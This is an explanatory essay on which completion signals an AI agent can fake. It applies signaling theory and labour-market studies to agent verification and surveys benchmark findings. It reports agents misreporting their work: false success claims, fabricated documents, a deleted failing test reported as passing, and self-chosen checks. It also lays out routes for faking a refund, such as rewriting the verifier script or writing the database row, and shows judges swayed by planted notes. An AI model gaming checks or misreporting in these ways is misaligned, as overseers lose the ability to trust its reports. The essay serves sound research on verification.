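# Which completion signals are hard for an AI agent to fake

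## What a completion signal is and what makes one costly to fake

A completion signal is evidence that a person or program accepts as showing that an AI agent has done its task. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to send messages, run code, fill in forms and operate other software on someone's behalf. People who give work to agents rarely watch them do it. They look instead at something the work leaves behind, which very often can also appear when the work hasn't been done.

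An online shop might, for example, ask its agent to refund a customer £40 for a broken kettle. Afterwards the manager might find a message from the agent ("refund issued"), a line in the agent's log recording a call to the payment service, a row in the shop's database with the status "refunded", or a confirmation from the bank that £40 has gone to the customer. Any of these signals could appear without the £40 reaching the customer's account, but some are much easier to fake than others. The agent can fake the message by writing two words, and the log line about as easily if it writes its own log. To fake the database row, it needs some way of changing the database. To fake a confirmation that the manager reads on the bank's own website, it would need something close to a break-in at the bank.

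The outcome is the state of affairs the task is meant to bring about, here the £40 in the customer's account. The verifier is whoever or whatever reads the signal and decides whether to accept it. Here that is the manager, but in another shop it could be a script that closes the ticket when the row changes. The agent's access is everything it can read, change or influence, including files, networks, passwords and people. The faking cost is the effort the agent would need to produce the signal without the outcome, using the easiest method available. A convincing copy of a bank's website may be hard to build, but if the manager also accepts a screenshot, the faking cost is only the effort of faking the screenshot.

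### When talk is free

Economists call a message like "refund issued" cheap talk. In the classic set-up described in *Not so cheap talk* (Hertel and Smith, 2012), an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, whose action then affects them both. The message costs nothing to send, whether it is true or false.

Messages that require no effort or resources to send can still carry information if the sender and receiver want the same thing. Fraser's example is a lost joey, which has nothing to gain from a misleading distress call because it wants to be found and its mother wants to find it. When interests conflict, such messages stop carrying information. *Communication and Common Interest* sketches how this happens: once lies are common, receivers gain nothing by listening, so they stop, and then senders gain nothing by talking.

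How much the manager should believe the two-word message therefore depends on what the agent's training rewarded. If it rewarded actual refunds, the agent and the manager are like the joey and its mother. If it rewarded reports that a reader found satisfactory, they may not be. The agent could well be truthful anyway, but the message is not separate evidence of that. A signal that takes no effort to fake is also easy to send by mistake. An agent that has misread an error code, for example, will write the same two words in good faith.

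### A degree that costs 4 or 12

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones when all of them claim to be able. His answer was a credential that takes more money, time and effort for less able applicants to earn. Suppose a degree raises an applicant's pay by 10, and earning it takes the equivalent of 4 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. The able applicant enrols because they gain 6, while the less able one would lose 2 and doesn't enrol. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if nobody learned anything on the course.

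The degree works as a signal only because it costs one group 4 and the other 12. Spence treated this difference as the critical assumption, according to *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a critical review of signaling theory in biology. If the cost were 4 for both groups, both would enrol and the degree would distinguish nobody. The same would happen if someone reduced the 12 to 3, which is roughly what language models have done to the written job application.

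In Spence's own example, less productive workers produce 1 and pay y for y units of education, while more productive workers produce 2 and pay half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get y* units if y* is above 1, and more productive workers will if it is below 2, so any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups perfectly. A threshold of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the more productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. Similarly, once a shop demands enough evidence from its agent that faking is no longer worthwhile, further requirements only add to the work of doing the task honestly.

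### Who has to pay

Biologists faced the same problem with peacocks. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that the tail convinces peahens because it is a burden. Only a strong male could survive with a huge tail, so a male that has survived with one has shown his strength. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later applied it to all animal communication, arguing that a signal has to be costly, even wasteful, to be reliable. The idea did badly at first. Penn and Számadó list three early models that found no support for it, and Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic evolution should favour males with one leg and one eye.

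In 1990, Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males choose how much to advertise and advertising costs weak males more than strong ones. He showed that signals in this model are honest, costly, and costlier for worse signallers, and concluded that Zahavi had been right. Most of the field came to agree.

But the model is nearly the same as Spence's, and the burden matters much less in it than Grafen thought. Penn and Számadó argue that the equations constrain only marginal costs, meaning the added cost of a little more display for a strong male and a weak one. The conclusion that honest males must bear a positive total cost came from a separate assumption, that the total cost to the worst signallers is exactly zero.

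Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, had already made the point with about the smallest game that can contain a signal. A signaller is in a High or a Low state, which the receiver cannot see. The signaller either makes a display or doesn't, and the receiver then accepts or rejects. Every signaller wants acceptance, which is worth $V$ more than rejection. The receiver wants to accept only High signallers. Let the display cost a High signaller $C_H$ and a Low signaller $C_L$. High signallers display if $V$ is greater than $C_H$, and Low signallers refrain if $C_L$ is greater than $V$. So the display separates them when

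$$C_L > V > C_H$$

Spence's degree fits, with 12 > 10 > 4. But 12 > 10 > 0 also fits, and so does 12 > 10 > −3, where displaying benefits the honest signaller. Hurd's imagined example is a bird that catches insects in flight and flies better with a long tail, which only high-quality males can grow at low cost. If the costs are instead 8 and 4, and the gain is still 10, everybody displays at a real cost and the receiver learns nothing. $C_L$ is the cost that keeps the display honest, and nobody incurs it as long as the system works.

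Honest signals can be cost-free even where signals vary by degree, as tails do, although Hurd thought this unlikely. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. In their simplest model, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost but dies if it advertises more, so every animal advertises truthfully. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) later worked out the general case in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, and found that the cost to honest signallers has no effect on whether honesty is stable. Real signals can still be costly. Lachmann and colleagues expect peacocks' tails to remain so, because a tail's cost depends on physiology and is unlikely to jump at exactly the point where exaggeration begins.

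A completion signal is hard to fake if the evidence would have taken a lot of effort to produce without making the refund, however much effort it actually took. A shop could make its agent write ten pages about every refund, but ten pages about an imaginary refund take about the same effort. Hurd (2010) makes a similar point about animals in *Honest Signaling*: adding an arbitrary cost to a signal does not make it more resistant to dishonest use. By contrast, a manager who checks the bank's website adds no work for an agent that has sent the money.

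Receivers can also make a signal costly to fake by punishing false signallers. Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the sparrow, whose black throat bib advertises fighting ability and takes few resources to grow. Other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. They can do this because fighting ability is easy to test, whereas a peahen can't check a male's genes before she chooses a mate. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use low-cost signals where their interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

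A manager can copy the sparrows by checking some refunds and penalising false reports. Suppose an accepted report is worth 10 to the agent and the manager checks one refund in ten. A false report then earns 9 on average before any penalty, so the penalty has to be above 90 to make lying unprofitable on average. With a penalty that large, an honest agent is punished heavily if the manager misreads its report. Sparrows face the same problem when a receiver misreads an honest signal.

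Lachmann and colleagues also argue that when the cost lies in producing a signal, natural selection favours signallers that find a less costly way to produce an equivalent one, and enough such discoveries could wreck the system. Signallers can't lower a cost that receivers impose. Training an agent on whatever its verifier accepts plausibly creates the same pressure to find less costly equivalents. Having the verifier impose the cost, as receivers do among the sparrows, would protect against this only while the agent had no influence over the verifier, which is a much less safe assumption for software than for birds.

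### Signals that only the real thing can produce

Some signals seem to be reliable without any penalty for faking them. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper used the term index signals for those that are informative because a physical or logical link ties them to what they indicate. For example, a tiger rears up and scratches a tree as high as it can reach, and other tigers can tell from the marks that a large animal holds the territory. A small tiger can't fake these marks because it can't reach that high. According to *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, by Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, costly signaling theory predicts that dishonest signals are too costly to fake, whereas the index hypothesis predicts that no one can fake them.

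It is hard to be sure that a signal is an index. Hurd gives the example of a toad's croak, which is deeper in larger animals because of the physics of sound. But the cost of croaking lower may be all that stops toads from doing so, which would make the croak look more like a costly signal. Penn and Számadó want biologists to call such signals "putative" indices until someone has demonstrated the constraint.

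That seems like good advice for completion signals too. The tiger's marks indicate its size only if it was standing on the ground. If a fallen trunk is leaning against the tree, a smaller tiger can stand on it and leave the same marks. When we call a signal unfakeable, we always mean that something with a particular kind of access can't fake it.

### Two routes for one agent

Spence's model needs one adjustment before it fits an AI agent. In his job market, ability is fixed before anyone enrols, and the applicant for whom a degree costs 12 is a different person from the one for whom it costs 4. But the same agent, with the same tools, can either send a refund or get the evidence of one accepted by some other means, so the signal depends on how much harder the second route is than the first. Greater ability doesn't necessarily widen that gap. It makes the degree easier for more able applicants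 in Spence's model, but it can make both routes easier for an agent.

The notation below comes from none of the signaling papers. It is bookkeeping for keeping track of which routes are open, and it predicts nothing until somebody fills in the prices. Write $A$ for the agent's access, $\mathcal{R}(A)$ for all the routes that $A$ leaves open for getting the signal accepted without the outcome, and $c(r)$ for the cost of a route $r$. The faking cost is then

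$$F(A) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(A)} c(r)$$

Costs include computing time, extra steps and the expected penalty if someone notices, all measured in the same units as the reward. If there is no way to fake the signal, $F(A)$ is infinite and the signal is an index. If there are ways to fake it but they all cost more than the reward, it is a costly signal.

When the agent's access widens from $A$ to $A'$, every route that was open stays open, and there may be new ones. The minimum over a set cannot be higher than the minimum over any of its subsets, so $F(A') \le F(A)$. More access therefore never raises the faking cost, provided the cost of each route stays the same. If a shop gives its agent access to the database and starts an audit log on the same day, the faking cost may well rise, but the log would be the cause.

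Back to the kettle, with invented prices. An accepted refund is worth 10 to the agent. Doing it properly costs 6, because the agent has to find the order, match the payment and get through a payment service that keeps timing out. The verifier is a script that looks for "refunded" in the database. There are four ways to satisfy the script without paying anyone:

- exploit a bug in the refund form that changes the status with no payment, at a cost of 14
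- talk a colleague in customer support into changing the status by hand, at a cost of 8
- rewrite the script so that it accepts everything, at a cost of 3
- write the row directly, at a cost of 1

The form comes with the job, so the bug is always within reach. Each of the other routes needs something extra.

| What the agent can reach | Cheapest fake | F(A) | Net gain from faking | Net gain from doing the task |
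|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund form only | Exploit the bug | 14 | −4 | 4 |
| Also the staff chat | Persuade a colleague | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Also the verifier's script | Rewrite the script | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Also the database | Write the row | 1 | 9 | 4 |

An agent with access only to the form loses money by faking. Once it can use the staff chat, faking turns a profit, so the signal would fail Spence's test, but it still holds up because the honest route pays better. With access to the script, the signal no longer holds up. The apparent effect of each piece of access depends on the order in which the agent gets them. If the shop had opened the database first, later access to the script would have changed nothing, because 1 is already less than 3. The table also simplifies by keeping the honest cost at 6. People usually grant access because it makes the real work cheaper, and then both routes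 get cheaper.

When a completion signal is easy to fake, the manager is relying on the agent's good character, with very little help from the evidence. This doesn't mean the agent will cheat. It may be trained well enough never to fake the signal, or it may be too careless to notice that it could.

### When the task is impossible

Suppose the customer has closed the account, so the £40 can't arrive. The last column of the table disappears. An agent that can reach only the form does best by leaving the refund alone, since faking loses 4. But an agent with the staff chat can earn 2 by persuading a colleague. Faking is now the only option that earns it anything, even though its access and the costs haven't changed. So $F(A)$ has to be above the cost of the work, which is 6 here, for tasks that the agent can certainly do, and above the whole reward of 10 if some of the tasks might be impossible.

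The shop can reduce this problem by paying something for an honest "I couldn't do it". A payment of 3 is more than the 2 the agent gets from persuading a colleague, but less than the 7 or the 9 further down the table. The payment has to stay below 4, because the agent can say "I couldn't do it" just as easily when it's false, and would otherwise do better by reporting failure on refunds it could have made.

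### What verifiable computation adds

Signaling theory allows for some lying. Hurd compares it to a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit and nobody can tell which. People still accept the bills but treat each one as worth $19. This works as long as the share of forgeries stays constant. That is much less reassuring when a single agent handles all the refunds, because an agent that finds one forgery that works can use it every time.

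Verifiable computation, the branch of computer science that studies how one machine can prove to another that it ran a program correctly, sets a stricter standard with two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim when the other machine follows the rules. Soundness means that the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability, whatever the other machine tries. In many systems, soundness holds only if that machine stays within a stated amount of computing power. If a check catches a false claim only half the time, 20 independent rounds of it let a false claim through about once in a million attempts. Both properties are necessary, because a verifier that rejects every claim is sound but useless. Unlike the table of faking routes, which contains only the routes that somebody thought of, a soundness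 theorem covers every route within its assumptions.

Those assumptions involve the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a signal to mean what people take it to mean. For the database row, this includes the database software, the list of accounts that can write to it, the script that reads it and the machines on which all of these run. For the bank's confirmation, it includes the bank's own records, the manager's browser and the connection between them. If the agent's access extends into the trusted base, it can fake the signal in ways that the soundness guarantee doesn't cover. Rewriting the script, for example, scores 3 in the table however good the database is. The guarantee also covers only the exact claim, which may fall short of the intended outcome. A flawless proof that the refund program finished running on the right order number doesn't show that the program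 pays the right customer.

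## Job applications after language models

A tailored job application used to signal ability much like a degree does in Spence's model. Language models have removed most of the effort of writing one, and one online marketplace has records detailed enough to show the effects.

On Freelancer.com, employers post small digital jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out roughly halfway through this period, in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform added a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button for workers on certain paid plans. Galdin and Silbert could see which workers had used the tool, although employers can't.

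### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions to measure how well it fitted the job. Five questions covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details or offered a plan, and four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

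Galdin and Silbert also knew how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying. One employer wanted a Shopify store where customers could design their own blankets. A worker who spent 33 seconds on the application mostly listed web technologies and scored 6.00. Another spent 2 minutes 11 seconds, mentioned choosing colours, adding text and uploading photos, and scored 14.79. After the platform's tool arrived, a worker used it to apply for a job building a car finance website in 31 seconds, and also scored 14.79. Another worker spent over two minutes applying for the same job without the tool and scored 10.93.

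Before ChatGPT, scoring about three points higher (one standard deviation) for tailoring a proposal to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. General quality made no detectable difference. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort, adjusting for how efficiently each worker wrote, the score added no detectable information about that outcome. The proposal was useful as a sign of the time spent on it, though the average applicant spent only 88 seconds on reading and writing combined.

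By spring 2024 the average score had risen from 5.16 to 7.50, and to 11.88 for proposals written with the platform's tool. The same workers' scores jumped when the tool arrived, so the rise wasn't just a change in who was applying. The value of one standard deviation of tailoring had fallen to $14.85. The standard deviation had also grown, so the effect of each point on hiring had fallen by almost two-thirds. Proposals with the highest scores had once had nearly four times the average chance of getting the job, but the hiring rate was now about the same across the scale.

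The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, and employers could still tell a well-tailored proposal from a poor one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. Among proposals written with the tool, more time went with a lower score, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker. They found the same pattern with older measures of text similarity, so it doesn't seem to come from a language model favouring machine-written text. The score also stopped predicting five-star work. Time spent still predicted it almost as well as before, but employers could no longer judge that time from the proposal.

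### Who gets hired without the signal

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. They needed to estimate workers' ability, which can't be observed directly. Their model assumes, as Spence's does, that abler workers find it easier to put effort into the signal. This let them infer each worker's ability by finding the level at which the worker's price and effort would be sensible choices. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals and had workers compete only on price and visible record.

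In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. A worker's reputation, country and speed of response explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they are a poor substitute for the proposal. More able workers also tend to need more money to take a job, which hurts them when employers have little besides price to judge by. Hiring falls most, by 24%, for able workers who need high pay. Wages fall by 5% and workers' overall gains by 4%. Employers gain very slightly, because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire.

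These figures describe a market in which employers put no value on tailoring, but in 2024 employers still put some value on it. The figures also depend on the assumption that willingness to spend time on a proposal reveals ability. The fall from $25.67 to $14.85 is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Why a slightly better letter proves nothing

Employers could ask for evidence that applicants have to produce themselves, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can send this kind of "hard signal" as well as an artifact, such as a cover letter, which AI can help make. Applicants are either strong or weak, and the employer sees the letter but not how the applicant produced it.

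AI saves weak applicants more effort because writing a good cover letter by hand takes them more. Suppose each unit of letter quality takes a weak applicant 10 units of effort by hand and a strong applicant 8. If AI cuts both to almost nothing, the weak applicant saves about 10 and the strong one about 8, so a subscription pays for itself sooner for the weak applicant. Vaccari assumes that AI narrows this gap in effort, and cites evidence that it improves weaker applicants' cover letters the most.

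In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, rescaled here, strong and weak applicants can end up looking alike. An applicant gains 100 from being taken for strong instead of weak. Four in five applicants are strong, so being taken for an average applicant is worth 80. An AI provider charges a subscription of about 35, with free use for up to 50 units of quality. All applicants do the longest work trial on offer and send a letter of 3.5 units.

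| | Weak applicant | Strong applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work trial | 45 | 0.9 |
| Cost of the letter | 35 (with AI) | 28 (by hand) |
| Total cost | 80 | 28.9 |
| Value of being taken for average | 80 | 80 |

The weak applicant just breaks even, which is enough to join in. A strong applicant would gain another 20 by standing out, but a slightly better letter isn't enough, because an extra unit costs the strong applicant 8 by hand and costs a weak applicant who already subscribes only 0.01. If the strong applicant subscribes too, both can improve their letters almost for free until the AI's help runs out at 50 units. The strong applicant's original cost advantage returns only at about 53 units, and getting there costs 33.5 more than the shared letter, which exceeds the gain of 20.

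Applicants all look alike when weak ones find it worthwhile to match the strong ones, and strong ones don't find it worthwhile to stand out. Strong applicants have less reason to stand out when most applicants are strong, because an average rating is then already close to the top one. If an average rating isn't enough to make matching worthwhile for weak applicants, some of them may drop out, which raises the average among those who remain until matching is worthwhile again. The results depend partly on how employers interpret letters they didn't expect to see. Where several outcomes are possible, Vaccari selects the one that applicants prefer, which favours shared letters.

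### When a longer trial tells the employer less

A trial long enough to cost a weak applicant 100 solves the problem, because the applicant then gains nothing by imitating a strong one. But a smaller extension may not help. Vaccari shows that the provider can respond by changing its prices so that the shared letter becomes less demanding as the trial gets longer. Weak applicants then keep sending the same letter as strong ones, and the employer learns no more than before.

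Offering a trial can also backfire. In another of Vaccari's examples, 95% of applicants are strong and there is no trial at first. Strong applicants have to prove themselves by letter, so the provider earns most by selling to them, and the letters reveal who is strong. Then an outside rule requires the employer to offer a trial that would cost a weak applicant 90. Strong applicants now need much less help with their letters, so the provider earns more by redesigning and repricing its tool for weak ones. A weak applicant pays 90 for the trial and 5 for a modest letter, and gets an average rating worth 95. The employer can no longer tell which applicants are strong and knows only that 95% of them are.

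Vaccari proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. An employer who foresaw this wouldn't choose the trial. The provider also needs market power. If two or more providers sell the same tool, competition can bring the subscription fee to zero, and the signals then separate strong applicants from weak ones again.

The subscription also separates this model from the one in *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), where workers buy AI output by the unit and submit it as their own. Without a subscription, an extra unit never costs a weaker worker less than it costs a stronger one, and in the paper's main equilibrium employers still learn exactly how able each worker is. The harm falls on the workers, because the less able buy output and the abler have to submit more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, the ablest work harder than they did before it existed.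 When the submitted work has no value of its own, as with a student's essay, nobody gains from access to AI and everyone above a certain ability loses.

This separation is fragile because each extra unit of submitted output raises pay by exactly what it costs to buy, so workers who buy output are indifferent to submitting slightly more. Cetemen and Ozdenoren describe other equilibria in which the least able workers look alike, but they argue that separation survives two reasonable changes to the model. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on their effort.

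In the Freelancer.com data, proposals seem to have become less informative, rather than applicants competing harder in a way that still separates strong from weak. Proposals grew from 89 words to 111 on average, but employers paid less for good ones, and proposal scores stopped predicting good work. This doesn't contradict Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, in which separation stops benefiting anyone as the price of AI output approaches zero, because a proposal that takes 31 seconds is close to that limit.

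### Moving to harder signals

Some institutions are already looking for evidence that AI can't easily supply. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an estimate by Cui and colleagues that the link between cover-letter quality and callbacks on Freelancer.com weakened by half after an AI writing tool arrived, while employers gave more weight to work histories. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also report that the accountancy body ACCA began moving its remote exams to test centres in March 2026.

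STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video with every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains the requirement by saying that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. At least one author must appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes to explain the results and the ideas behind the proofs. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Production quality doesn't count, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

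The video is a weaker signal than a supervised trial because nobody interrupts with questions, and an author could rehearse an AI-written script. But talking through a proof for twenty minutes is probably much harder for someone who doesn't understand it. The committee describes the new rules as experiments.

### What carries over to agents

An agent can write a long, polished report about an imaginary refund as easily as about a real one. If a manager rewards the agent for taking more steps or running for longer, it can easily do both without making the refund. Time spent still predicted good work on Freelancer.com after the scores had stopped doing so, but employers there never saw the timings, so workers had no reason to inflate them.

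The harder signals carry over less well because they show what a person can do, rather than whether a particular task was done. An employer needs a work trial because it has to choose someone before the work exists. A trial could show that the shop's agent can make refunds, but not that it refunded the customer's £40. Similarly, an author can give an excellent talk about a theorem whose proof has a gap. The shop's manager has an advantage over the employer because there should be a payment to look for by the time the agent reports back.

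## An agent's report checked against the database

In a simulated shop or airline, the tester knows what the database should contain once the agent has finished, so a program can count how often agents report work they haven't done. tau2-bench is a set of such simulations, with a public leaderboard hosted by the company Sierra. In each test, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a different flight or a refund. The agent replies to the customer and uses tools to look up and change records.

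### A refund of $686

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The database had no record of this.

The scoring program can catch such a failure without reading the message. Each task specifies the state the database should end up in, and the program compares the actual database with it when the conversation ends. For airline and retail tasks the match has to be exact, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), and a separate score covers what the agent told the customer. The airline's database didn't match, so the run failed no matter how convincing the message was.

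This check is hard to fake because the agent never sees the expected state, and the obvious way to produce it with the tools provided is to make the right changes. There is also no outcome outside the database, since the simulation contains no real card.

### How often agents report success after failing

Advani calls the $686 case a false success: the agent claims to have finished when the record shows that it hasn't. To measure how common this is, Advani collected 9,876 leaderboard runs from eight model families. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim success ("successfully", "you're all set") and phrases that admit failure ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). Messages with both or neither went into a third group.

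| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. But the phrases show only what the agent claimed, and the score shows only that something in the final state was wrong. An agent that issued the refund but got another detail of the booking wrong could therefore also count as a false success.

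The percentages are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. If every successful run ended with a confident message, about 12% of the confident messages in the airline and retail tests would be false. The real share is probably higher, because some successful runs end with the agent correctly refusing a request.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, tended to explain in its reasoning why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

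In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the database, so the customer has to rely on the agent's report. In the telecom tests, which include fixing a customer's device, the simulated customer also has tools and can see whether the fix worked. If the agent wrongly declares the problem solved, the customer will presumably say so before the conversation ends. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way and it produced just 15 false successes. The phrase lists also lean towards refunds and bookings, so they may miss some telecom claims. Even if every unclear telecom message were a false success, the rate would be 21%, less than half the rate in the other two domains.

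### Asking another model to judge

A company without an expected final state to check against might ask a second language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five models and several sets of instructions, and measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 50%. The best result, 64%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the transcript without the agent's final message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't improve on that. GPT-4o scored 49% when it read the whole transcript.

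The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the database. A much simpler program that counts words and short phrases scored 83% on tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a company had time to review one run in ten, reviewing the runs this program flagged would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Like the judges, the program reads only the conversation, so an agent trained to avoid its alarms could probably learn to do so by writing differently.

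Most of the judges Advani tested were already old, and newer ones may read more carefully, but some failures don't show up in anything a judge can read. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent make repeated changes and measured the results with simulated users whom the agent couldn't reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought none. Of the changes their strongest judge accepted, 44% had made things worse. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it was right, the same judge stopped accepting false progress. This was a small pilot, with one agent and few tasks.

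Giving the judge access to the database helps only if it acts on what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools for running code and querying databases, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run. The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the run because the note said the work was incomplete. On most test sets, it was easier to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. The note had about half as much effect when it appeared among the agent's own messages, which is closer to a judge reading an agent's report.

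### Mistakes, carelessness and deception

A false report may be an honest error, where the agent has reason to think it succeeded. It may be careless, where the agent didn't check or its own record contradicts the claim. Or it may be deception, where the agent knows the report is false.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping website, and the testers had the network send back a forged success message. The agent reported that the return was finished without checking the order's status, which was close to an honest error that many people would have made.

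Agents also make mistakes even when they check their work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents tested their first complete solution in more than 99% of cases, but found a fault in 61% of the wrong ones. Only 52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own test were correct.

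In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed in Terminal-Bench 4, a collection of hard command-line tasks. Thirty-five of the runs ended with a final report, and in every one the agent said it had verified all the requirements. One task was to design a games console whose video output matched a reference image pixel for pixel. The agent couldn't see the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. It made real repairs, but a small mismatch remained. The agent then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output, found no difference and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The agent had chosen a test that its work would pass, though it is debatable whether this was an honest error or a careless one.

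Carelessness is easier to establish when the agent's own record contradicts its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files short enough for each model to take in all at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line from it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

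Sometimes an agent claims to have completed a step just beyond the one it checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so they never reached the proposal it was supposed to update.

The same problem occurs with robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), by Bai, Zeng and colleagues, agents control robot arms and must decide when a task is finished without seeing the scorer's verdict. In simulation, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again. But when Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge the last camera images the agent had received, the judge spotted 70.2% of Claude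 Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge of Codex's claims used the same underlying model as Codex. Language models can evidently recognize false claims of success when they see direct evidence of the outcome without the agent's account of it.

The clearest signs of deception come from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents 200 tasks with something broken or missing. In tasks where the user asked for a document that didn't exist, agents fabricated it without saying so 45% of the time, on average across eleven models. The rate was 70% for one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and zero for GPT-5, which often wrote a substitute file but labelled it as synthetic. In other tasks, agents recorded in their logs that they had found nothing ("Dose found: None") and then gave a specific figure. Telling Kimi K2 not to guess and to report problems reduced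 its rate of concealment on a set of file-reading tasks from 83% to 50%.

Guo and colleagues count a report as deceptive whenever it makes the task look more successful than it was, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Logs like the one about the dose come close to showing intent, but most false reports don't come with such a log. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), for example, some agents that had to navigate and handle objects reported success after making no progress. Their behaviour was consistent with either misjudging the situation or using the report as a way to stop.

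False reports look much rarer in ordinary use, although the available figures cover only severe cases. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Zhang used a language model to check for "overselling", which includes presenting unfinished work as done, and found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one session, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that all the tests had been converted. These rates can't be compared directly with Advani's 45%, because Zhang counted all sessions, including successful ones, and "severe" covers only blatant or consequential cases.

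A database check will show that the refund is missing whatever the agent believed, but the shop's next step depends on why the report was wrong. An agent that misread a response may need clearer error messages, and a careless one may need to look at the order again before it reports. If the agent fabricated evidence, the shop also has to stop relying on the agent's logs and any files it could have written.

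### How to check the outcome directly

An external state check looks for the outcome in the system where it should appear, without relying on the agent's report. For the kettle, the shop should write down what counts as success before the agent starts. That might be one new £40 refund against this order, to the card used to pay for it. If the agent chooses the condition later, it can choose a comparison that its work passes, as Kimi K3 did with the console.

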